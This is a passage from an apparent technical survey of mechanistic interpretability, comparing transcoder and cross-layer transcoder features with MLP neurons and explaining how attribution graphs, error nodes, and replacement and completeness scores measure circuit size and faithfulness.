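The combined circuit and the separate ones each had 5% of the edges, so each separate circuit must have included many unnecessary edges. This is another reason to be careful with circuit sizes that researchers set in advance, like the top 10% in Gemma.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples with similar attributions and then finding one circuit per group. This could give several short circuits that are easier to understand than one long one, but it wouldn't reduce the number of different nodes the model uses over the whole task.

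### Finding a named variable

Features might shorten circuits, and they might also make it easier to find where a model stores a particular piece of information. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has a separate track for finding this information. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model of the task. For "12 + 9 =", one variable could be whether to carry a one. A method then has to find the part of a hidden vector that represents that variable.

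The test takes the part of the vector that a method has picked out for a variable and replaces it with the same part from a run on another prompt, where the variable has a different value. If the method has found the right part, the model's answer should change exactly as the causal model predicts. Distributed alignment search, which uses supervised training to find directions for the chosen variable, did best. SAE features did no better than the vector's standard dimensions, called output coordinates here.

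This is weak evidence about circuit size, because the benchmark measures how well a method can control one variable at one place, while a circuit has to account for the whole path from input to output. A shorter circuit can give less control. In the earlier example, using one feature instead of eight neurons shortens the circuit, but copying the feature from another prompt changes only 70% of the concept, while copying all eight neurons changes all of it.

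The supervised method also has an unfair advantage over SAEs, because it is trained to find a specified variable, while an SAE learns its features without reference to any task. Output coordinates don't have this advantage, since they involve no training. Features still didn't beat them here, although output coordinates were the weak baseline in the agreement experiments.

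## Transcoder features against the MLP neurons they replace

An SAE describes one activation vector but doesn't show how an MLP block computed it. To trace a circuit through the block, researchers have to go through its neurons or replace it with a transcoder, which imitates the block using its own sparse features. A path through a transcoder is short by design, but the tail gets shorter only if the features do something the neurons don't. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that in the later layers of many models, about half of the active features are close copies of single neurons.

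### From one feature to the next

An SAE feature just before an MLP block affects a feature just after it through nearly all of the block's neurons. The total effect varies with the input, because each neuron's response depends on everything else it receives. For example, if a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, two features that each add 0.8 to the input have no effect alone but together produce an output of 0.6.

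Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by training a transcoder for each block. For an input $x$, it computes

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and $z(x)$ lists the feature activations. Training minimises

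$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises differences from the block's real output, and the second keeps most features inactive. An SAE's loss has the same form, but the SAE is trained to reconstruct its own input.

Each feature has an encoder $e_i$, the direction it reads, and a decoder $d_i$, the direction it writes. Feature $i$ in one block therefore contributes

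$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later block. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, the contribution is 2, and if feature $i$ is inactive, the contribution is zero. A later feature may have strong connections to many earlier ones, but only a few of those are active on any one prompt.

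The formula covers the direct path along the residual stream and treats normalisation as a constant. For paths through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues hold the attention pattern fixed and carry $e_j$ back through the head's weights.

With a transcoder, a circuit can go from feature to feature without listing the neurons in between. But the first-order effects of the features and the error node add up to the same total as those of the neurons, so a transcoder with one feature per neuron would not shorten the circuit.

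### The 2024 comparisons

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for GPT-2 small and for two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At equal sparsity, the transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well as SAEs did. But when transcoders replaced every MLP block in GPT-2 small at once, their errors added up and the loss rose from 3.59 to 4.23, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.9 on a typical token. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, later found transcoder features significantly easier to interpret than SAE features trained on the same model and data.

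Neither result compares transcoder features with neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues made this comparison on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years. For one late MLP block, they ranked the neurons and the transcoder features by how much their activations varied with the starting year. They then set all but the top $k$ neurons, or all but the top $k$ features, to zero and measured how much more probability the model gave to valid years than to invalid ones.

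With fewer than 24 units, features did better than the same number of neurons, but adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance. Dunefsky and colleagues plot both curves but give no percentages, so there is no node count at 50% or 90%. The result is evidence that features do better at the head of the curve, but it is little evidence about the tail. The test also covers only one block, with the rest of the model intact. Ranking by variance can also place a harmful feature ahead of a useful one.

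### When a feature is a neuron under another name

By 2026 the claim that neurons were a poor basis had become more doubtful, partly because Arora and colleagues had found small neuron circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They first had to put neurons in a form comparable to features.

A neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two signals, $g$ (after a nonlinearity) and $u$. When $g$ is large, the nonlinearity barely changes it, and the activation is approximately

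$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about equal, the second square is close to zero, and the neuron responds only to $g+u$, which is a single direction in the input. If they are about equal but opposite in sign, it responds to $g-u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. At each token they keep only the $k$ strongest units in a layer, with $k$ between 32 and 128. This sparsified MLP works like a narrow transcoder whose features are the neurons.

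A transcoder feature counts here as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder closely match the input and output directions of a single neuron. The threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, or 0.6 in some of the tests. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance. They are not exact copies either, since at a similarity of 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. In the same model, the median neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron, so it seems to pick out only some of the contexts in which the neuron is active.

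*Sparse MLP Distillation* described a similar effect in a tiny model trained on children's stories. The author trained a sparse MLP, four times as wide as the original, to imitate one block. About 29% of its units wrote in almost the same direction as an original neuron, roughly one unit for every neuron. These "neuron simulators", as the author calls them, were active more often than the other units and accounted for most of the imitation, but they were no easier to interpret than the original neurons. Their encoders matched those of the neurons only weakly, so most would fail the 2026 definition, yet one that the author checked had a correlation of 0.99 with its neuron. Matching weights may therefore undercount such features.

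The table gives the percentage of neuron features among all active features and among the nodes of attribution graphs. (The first two columns use the 0.7 threshold and the last two use 0.6. The last two rows are cross-layer transcoders.)

| Model | Active, first half of layers | Active, second half | Graph nodes, first third of layers | Graph nodes, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% | 23% | 46% |
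| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% | 19% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% | 22% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% | 29% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43% | 35% | 17% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 25% | 10% | 39% |

Neuron features make up a much smaller part of the dictionary, for example 7% in the second half of Gemma 3 4B, but they are active far more often than other features. According to the paper's summary, they account for over half of all activations in late layers. Averaged over the second half of the model, this holds for 7 of the 13 transcoders.

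The graph columns matter more for circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski also pruned the graphs from 100 features per token to the 10 most influential. This raised the share of neuron features from 70% to 77% in the last third of Gemma 3 27B and lowered it from 22% to 11% in the first third. The most influential features in late layers therefore mostly reproduce MLP neurons, while those in early layers mostly do not.

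### Better reconstruction, worse predictions

A transcoder can be compared with a sparsified MLP in two ways. One is to measure reconstruction error, the share of variance in the block's output that the replacement misses. The other is to run the model with the replacements in place and measure how far its next-token probabilities move from the original's, usually by KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical.

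Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result in Gemma 3 4B when they only discarded the weaker neurons, which left more than 100% of the variance unexplained. After they trained a linear map to correct each sparsified block's output, the sparsified MLPs had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, but their reconstructions were still worse. The sparsified MLPs also had the lower KL divergence in the other models.

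The correction changes the direction each neuron writes in but leaves the neurons and their activations the same, so it adds no nodes to a circuit. It makes the comparison less fair, though, because the map was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, while the transcoders had no such correction. Transcoders with the same extra training might catch up. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained connection from the block's input straight to its output, the sparsified MLPs reconstructed better than the transcoders in the comparison across models, but their KL divergence did not improve.

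The two researchers also trained their own transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, with 32 active features per token, and these give a cleaner example. A transcoder initialized with random directions left 19.5% of the variance unexplained and had a KL divergence of 1.29. One initialized with the neurons' directions left 20.9% unexplained but had a lower KL divergence of 1.16. The difference is small. Another method that pulled features towards combinations of neurons made both measures worse, so staying close to the neurons doesn't guarantee better predictions.

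A dictionary with better reconstruction can still give worse predictions because, as in the Pythia-70M SAEs, the variance in an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. A dictionary that leaves 1% of the variance unexplained can predict the next token worse than one that leaves 10%, if the 1% determines that token and later layers do not use the 10%.

Correlations in the training data can also hide a wrong computation. Suppose the block copies input A to its output, and input B always equals A in the data. A transcoder that copies B instead has no reconstruction error. When other replacements in the model make A and B differ, its output is wrong, and a circuit built from it gives the wrong cause. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls the property this transcoder lacks mechanistic faithfulness and suggests comparing Jacobians, which list how much each output changes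 with a small change in each input. Here the block's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so their similarity is zero. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a related failure in a toy model, where a dictionary turns a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps.

### What the other features contribute

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in real models. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and the other features alone scored about 0.05. In late layers, sparsified MLPs scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

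The test gives low scores to features that merge neurons, which are the ones that could shorten a circuit. Suppose eight neurons always act together, their reading and writing directions are all at right angles, and one feature replaces them by reading the sum of their inputs and writing the sum of their outputs. The feature is exactly right whenever the eight act together. But its Jacobian also links each neuron's input to the other seven outputs, so its similarity to the true Jacobian is only $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35. We should therefore expect useful merging to account for some of the low score, but merging a few neurons probably doesn't fully explain a score of 0.05.

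A second test is whether the same features appear when training starts from a different random seed. In a TopK transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, the number matched rose only to 22,000, about half of them neuron features. Many of the unmatched features had barely moved from their random initial directions, which would explain why they differ between runs.

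The result was different for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 were stable across seeds, but only about 13,000 were neuron features. So at least 54,000 stable features were not copies of single neurons. This is a large exception to the paper's conclusion that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain it. These features are the most promising place to look for compression, since artefacts change with the random seed and these features didn't.

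### One feature for eight neurons

Transcoder features have a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts, but not on the general tasks that Shabalin and Piotrowski tried first. These were 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages. For each task, they took the single best neuron and the single best transcoder feature and scored them by AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons did slightly better in all eight models, by 0.01 to 0.07.

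They then tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", in the first six layers, and single features detected them better than single neurons did. At the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.891, the best single feature 0.988, and a classifier using eight neurons 0.991. One feature therefore detected phrases about as well as eight neurons, which is close to the saving in the earlier example of a concept spread over eight neurons.

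The features were also easier to interpret. For 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the phrase, compared with 0% for neurons. But the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder and 21.7% for one trained to work at several dictionary sizes. These percentages measure how well features detect phrases, not whether they cause predictions, so they don't measure circuit size.

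The two kinds of unit are closer in general readability. A language model was given ten texts for each of two units and had to decide which unit an eleventh text belonged to. It was about as accurate for neurons as for features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the full range. A neuron's weaker activations often mix several meanings, and the tail of a circuit probably contains many of these weaker activations.

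### Four behaviours up close

Addition allows the most direct comparison of counts. Other researchers had traced it in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and zeroing them lowers accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the output. The widest public transcoder had 87 such features, and removing all of them lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Two other transcoders had 48 and 50. The 28 neurons count as 56 units when split by sign, so the transcoders with 48 and 50 features shortened the description by only 14% and 11%, and the one with 87 made it longer.

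Of the 87 features, 63 closely match the neurons' output directions. Removing only these lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 to be artefacts of training. But removing both groups did far more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may act as backups, or accuracy may stay high until the total damage passes some limit.

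The second case is translating the Russian word for "red" in Gemma 3 4B. Three neurons in layer 22 are active, of which one responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding pieces of words such as "ted". In one TopK transcoder, three features appear instead, and all respond most strongly to "red" alone. The count is unchanged, but the features are much easier to understand. Two of them are approximately sums of four neurons, with similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. In a Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer, only neuron features appeared at this point, and one still mixed "red" with "transparent".

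Models also track how far along a line of text they are, so that they can break it at the right width. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the eight features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B that are most clearly selective for one position in the line. Seven of them each closely follow a single neuron. Under a looser criterion, 142 features across all layers are selective for some position, but only 27 of these are neuron features.

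The last case used only neurons. Gemma 3 27B's chat version produces expressions of distress when users repeatedly reject its answers to impossible puzzles. The researchers selected 41 neurons with related meanings from an attribution graph, then reversed and amplified their output. The share of conversations with a high distress rating fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks did not change. These neurons clearly have a strong influence on the behaviour, but the remaining 31% suggests that they don't fully account for it.

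### How much shorter a circuit could get

The more features match single neurons, the less a transcoder can shorten a circuit. Suppose 60% of the features in a late-layer circuit each match one neuron, as in Gemma 3 4B, and the other 40% each combine four neurons, as in the "red" example. Rewriting the circuit in neurons would make it $0.6 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2$ times as long. For the transcoder circuit to be ten times shorter, the other 40% would each have to combine 23 or 24 neurons, with no neuron used twice. Real features do overlap (the two "red" features share three of their four neurons), so the difference in length is even smaller. Transcoders can shorten circuits more in early layers, because fewer features there match single neurons.

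This estimate ignores that a neuron feature is active less often than its neuron, so it can drop out of circuits where the neuron's activity is irrelevant. The estimate also ignores error, which Shabalin and Piotrowski measured in attribution graphs. They compared replacement scores, the share of influence on the output that runs from the input tokens through features rather than starting at an error node. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than sparsified MLPs, but TopK transcoders did not. Some transcoders therefore give more compact graphs, depending on how they were trained. The comparison did not include a count of how many features or neurons it takes to recover 90% of a behaviour when the rest of the model is removed.

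Researchers can also list what is in a sparsified MLP's error, which they can't do for a transcoder's. Before any correction, the sparsified MLP's error is the sum of the neurons it discarded.

The gap between MLP neurons and transcoder features may be narrower in newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about as many as some transcoders have features. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, another mixture-of-experts model, the chosen neuron's strongest example contained the right two-word phrase in 20.1% of cases, compared with 0% in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for most mixture-of-experts models.

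## Cross-layer transcoders: how much of an attribution graph runs through error nodes

A transcoder for a single MLP block shortens the path through that block, but a signal that many blocks repeat still needs a new feature in each one. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features can write to many layers. These graphs had shorter paths from the prompt to the answer, and less of their influence came from error nodes. The two improvements are closely connected, because a shorter path has fewer chances to end in an error.

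### One feature for many layers

Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer. It has a separate output direction for the MLP block in that layer and for every later MLP block. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

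The reconstruction of the tenth block's output therefore adds up contributions from features in layers 1 to 10. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert d_i \rVert\,a_i\big),$$

where $d_i$ is all of feature $i$'s output directions joined into one long vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty comes close to counting the active features. A strongly active feature that writes to ten layers costs hardly more than one that writes to a single layer.

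Ameisen and colleagues expected this to help because models seem to spread some computations over several layers. Amplification is the extreme case. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written by an early layer makes up a smaller share of the stream unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition, while a CLT can represent them all with one.

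The drawback of a cross-layer transcoder is its larger dictionary. In a model with 17 MLP blocks, a feature in the first layer has 17 output directions and a feature in the last has one. If every layer has the same number of features, the average is nine output directions per feature, compared with one for a per-layer transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for 18L, an 18-layer research model with 17 MLP blocks, and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. The largest CLTs compare as follows.

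| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |

The error is a squared quantity, so 11.5% means the missing vector is about a third as long as the output, and 21.7% means it is nearly half as long. The Haiku dictionary missed more even though it had three times as many features and used more of them per token.

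### The replacement model and its corrected copy

The strictest test of a CLT is to run the model with every MLP block's output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. Attention works as usual in this replacement model, but reconstruction errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Using features alone, 18L's replacement model with the largest CLT predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. Per-layer transcoders did worse. Ameisen and colleagues tested only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many predictable tokens.

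The attribution graphs therefore use a corrected copy, the local replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues build separately for each prompt. They run the original model once and then make three changes:

- The CLT replaces the MLP blocks, as before.
- The attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation stay fixed at their values from the original run.
- At every layer and token position, the copy adds the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.

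This copy matches the original exactly. Its first MLP block receives the correct input, so the features activate as they did in the original run, and adding the stored error gives the correct output. The next block therefore also receives the correct input, and so on up to the final logits.

An exact match is no evidence that the CLT is good, because the stored errors could account for the whole match, as with the empty dictionary earlier. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. To judge the explanation, we need to know how much of the computation runs through the errors and whether the copy still behaves like the model when something changes.

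### From edges to influence

An attribution graph has a node for every prompt token, every active feature at each position, and each of the most likely next tokens (enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten). It also has an error node for each MLP block at each position. With 88 active features and 17 error nodes per token, a ten-token prompt in 18L gives about 880 feature nodes and 170 error nodes.

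The weight of an edge is the source's activation times a fixed connection strength, as in the circuits of Dunefsky and colleagues. For a CLT feature, the connection strength adds up everything the feature writes before the target's layer, so one edge can represent the combined effect of many MLP blocks.

In 18L's graph for the acronym "NDAG" (the National Digital Analytics Group), one feature promotes tokens beginning with "DA". Its two largest inputs are features for "digital" (0.098) and "analyses" (0.083). The third largest (0.071) is the layer 12 error node, where the trace stops. Smaller inputs come from four other error nodes.

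An error like this matters only as much as the feature it feeds. To measure the influence of every node on the answer, Ameisen and colleagues replace the edge weights with their absolute values and divide them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. Call the result $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. An entry of $A^2$ is

$$(A^2)_{ts} = \sum_u A_{tu}A_{us},$$

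which adds up all two-step paths from $s$ to $t$. Similarly, $A^3$ covers three-step paths, so the total over paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots.$$

All edges run forwards through the model, so no path is longer than the number of layers allows, and the sum ends. Multiplying out gives $(I - A)(I + A + A^2 + \cdots) = I$, because all the other terms cancel. Therefore $I + B = (I - A)^{-1}$, and

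$$B = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The output's row of $B$ lists every node's influence on the answer. If several answers are likely, their rows are averaged, weighted by probability.

A node's influence can also be read as the probability that a random walk backwards from the output visits it. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share. Every walk ends at a prompt token or an error node.

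The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token:

$$R = \sum_{s \,\in\, \text{tokens}} B_{\text{out},\,s}.$$

The completeness score gives partial credit. Let $w_t$ be the influence of a node $t$ that has inputs, with a weight of 1 for the output itself, and let $e_t$ be the share of its inputs that comes directly from error nodes. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

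The replacement score treats a path that passes through four features and then reaches an error node as a complete failure, while the completeness score penalizes only the path's last step.

### A graph worked by hand

Take a graph with one token, one feature, two error nodes and one output. The feature receives 3 from the token and −1 from the first error node. The output receives 6 from the feature, 2 directly from the token and −2 from the second error node. Taking absolute values and dividing by the totals gives these shares:

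| Target | Token | Error 1 | Error 2 | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Output | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

These are the only nonzero rows of $A$. The only two-step paths go through the feature, so the output's row of $A^2$ is 0.60 times the feature's row, which gives 0.45 for the token and 0.15 for the first error node. There are no longer paths. Adding the two rows gives the output's row of $B$:

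| | Token | Error 1 | Error 2 | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the output | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The replacement score is 0.65, and the remaining 0.35 comes from the two error nodes. In the completeness score, the output has weight 1 and gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, while the feature has weight 0.60 and gets 75%. The completeness score is therefore $(0.80 + 0.60 \times 0.75)/1.60 = 0.78$.

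If a second feature is added between the token and the first feature, and it also takes 25% of its input from its own error node, completeness falls only from 0.78 to 0.77, because every node is about as well explained as before. The replacement score falls more, from 0.65 to 0.54, because most of the token's influence now passes through an additional feature that gets part of its input from an error node.

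### Two scores from one prompt, path length from another

Ameisen and colleagues give the following figures for 18L, with 10 million features in each kind of dictionary.

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two scores describe a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The path lengths describe another, an analogy about capital cities. It is unclear how typical these prompts are. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs behind the scores "representative", but also say that their examples will include graphs with especially high or low scores. They also plot curves of averages over 260 prompts, which show the same pattern. Moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest improvement,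 and adding features brought large but diminishing ones.

The two kinds of dictionary have almost the same completeness, so a typical node is about equally well explained in both. Their replacement scores are far apart. A rough calculation suggests why. If every step of a path had the same chance of avoiding an error, and that chance equalled the completeness score, a path of average length would get through with probability

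$$0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40.$$

The results are close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is an illustration rather than a fit, because it combines figures from two prompts and real errors are not spread evenly along a path.

The definitions allow a better check that uses only the "telephone" prompt. The sum of the weights $w_t$ is the average number of steps in a backward walk; call it $N$. The chance that the walk ends at an error is the sum of $w_t e_t$, so it follows that

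$$1 - R = N\,(1 - C).$$

In the first hand-worked graph, $N$ is 1.6, and $1.6 \times 0.21875 = 0.35$. For the CLT, $N$ is $0.39/0.20$, about 2.0 steps, and for the per-layer transcoders it is $0.63/0.22$, about 2.9. These step counts are lower than the path lengths in the table partly because they include walks that end early at an error node.

If the per-layer graph kept its 22% chance of reaching an error node at each step but had paths as short as the CLT graph's, its replacement score would rise from 0.37 to about 0.57. That would close most of the gap to the CLT graph's 0.61. On this prompt, the CLT does better mainly because its paths are shorter, and only slightly because each node is better explained.

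### The tail among the features

Unpruned graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, which is far too many to read. Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph by ranking its nodes by influence and keeping the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and lowers completeness by about 20%.

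The acronym curve quoted earlier comes from this procedure. The last column of the table below gives the average gain from each additional ten nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Gain per ten added nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | – |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 | 0.043 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 0.016 |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | 0.004 |

The benefit of an extra node falls about tenfold over this range. Pruned nodes count as errors when the score is recalculated, so pruning moves the tail into the unexplained part instead of removing it.

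The graph itself contains a similar tail. Ameisen and colleagues note that each feature receives many small inputs, so it is hard to say briefly what activated it. To simplify their diagrams, they merge related features into groups, such as three features for "digital" in different contexts, and leave out parts they consider necessary but boring. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain. The scores of 0.58 to 0.87 apply to the pruned graphs, not to the simplified diagrams most readers look at.

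A larger dictionary reduces the error but can lengthen the tail across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them at any dictionary size. With 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. With 30 million, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. Each graph may be cleaner with the larger dictionary, but explaining all twelve prompts takes more features.

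Pruning also affects which dictionary is best. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind trained transcoders at several levels of sparsity and pruned their graphs to different sizes. For a graph of a given size, the best results came from a dictionary with about five to ten times as many active features as remained after pruning. Training the dictionary to be as sparse as the final graph gave a worse graph, so it seems better to let the dictionary learn a long tail of features and then prune it.

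Mazur and colleagues used the same kind of pruning on an image-generating model, but it removed much less. After they merged each feature's copies across positions, the 80% rule cut the number of nodes by a factor of only 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about ten. However, they never prune error nodes, and merging had already removed most of the repetition.

### The neuron baseline

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from neurons, setting activations below a threshold to zero. They tried a range of thresholds for the general comparison, but for the graphs they chose one at which the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as features from their smallest dictionaries. CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on every measure of reconstruction and interpretability, and both did far better than the neurons.

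This comparison answers the reasonable question of how much of the model is left if we keep only the strong activations that people can interpret. But it is a poor test of how many neurons a circuit needs, because a neuron's effect also depends on how much each unit of activation changes the answer. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 and changes the answer by 0.01 per unit, while another has an activation of 0.5 and changes it by 0.4 per unit. Their effects are 0.05 and 0.20. A threshold of 1 keeps the first neuron and discards the second, even though the second has four times the effect.

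Ranking by attribution, which gave Arora and colleagues their 200-neuron circuit in Llama, would lead to the opposite choice. The CLT also has an advantage in training, because its penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's output directions, which accounts for how much the feature writes. The neuron threshold ignores output weights and removes all negative activations, which can also carry information.

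Keeping every neuron would avoid error nodes, but the graph would be enormous. A fairer comparison would keep equal numbers of neurons and features, choose both by their influence on the answer, and compare the replacement scores. Ameisen and colleagues don't report one, so their results don't show whether a CLT circuit is shorter than the best neuron circuit with the same share of error.

### What short paths leave out

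For the capital-city prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph merges these into a few features in layer 1, which makes it easier to read. The trace is also more robust, because a single missing feature in a chain of seven would cut off everything before it.

However, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the model works this way, the shorter graph has left out part of the mechanism, and its replacement score doesn't reveal the omission because the score is higher for shorter paths whether or not the model's own computation is short.

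The sparsity penalty can encourage such shortcuts. Suppose a feature in layer 1 reliably activates another in layer 2, which then writes the answer. A CLT can have the first feature write the answer directly into layer 2's output and leave the second inactive. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one active feature instead of two, so the penalty is lower. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds that common sparsity penalties favour this shortcut in the toy model described earlier. It also presents preliminary evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits in real language models.

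Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs describe real causes by changing features and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions. On 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activation size did. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify the right features. However, part of the agreement is automatic, because direct edges describe fixed linear effects when attention is frozen. An experiment is almost bound to confirm those edges, so only the effects further along the path are a real test.

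A broader test applied the same disturbance to the model and to its local replacement, and compared how each changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever the sizes of the changes. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart gradually, but the sizes could become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation is responsible, because it stops the local replacement from rescaling a disturbance as the model does.

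Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, although they had less reconstruction error and better graph scores. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities and a smaller initial squared error, but in the largest ones that error grew somewhat faster over the layers. So the CLT's much higher replacement score did not come with a similar improvement in predicting how the model responds to changes.

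Steering experiments also need unusually strong interventions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used *circuit-tracer*, their open-source library for building these graphs, to trace the Dallas question in Gemma 2 2B with a CLT of 2.5 million features. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. Sacramento's probability was then 0.30, and Austin's fell from 0.44 to 0.09. The features affect the answer, but if they represented the whole concept of Texas, setting them to zero should have been enough to remove it. Ameisen and colleagues needed similarly strong interventions and suspect that their features capture the mechanisms only partly.

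### Scores on open models

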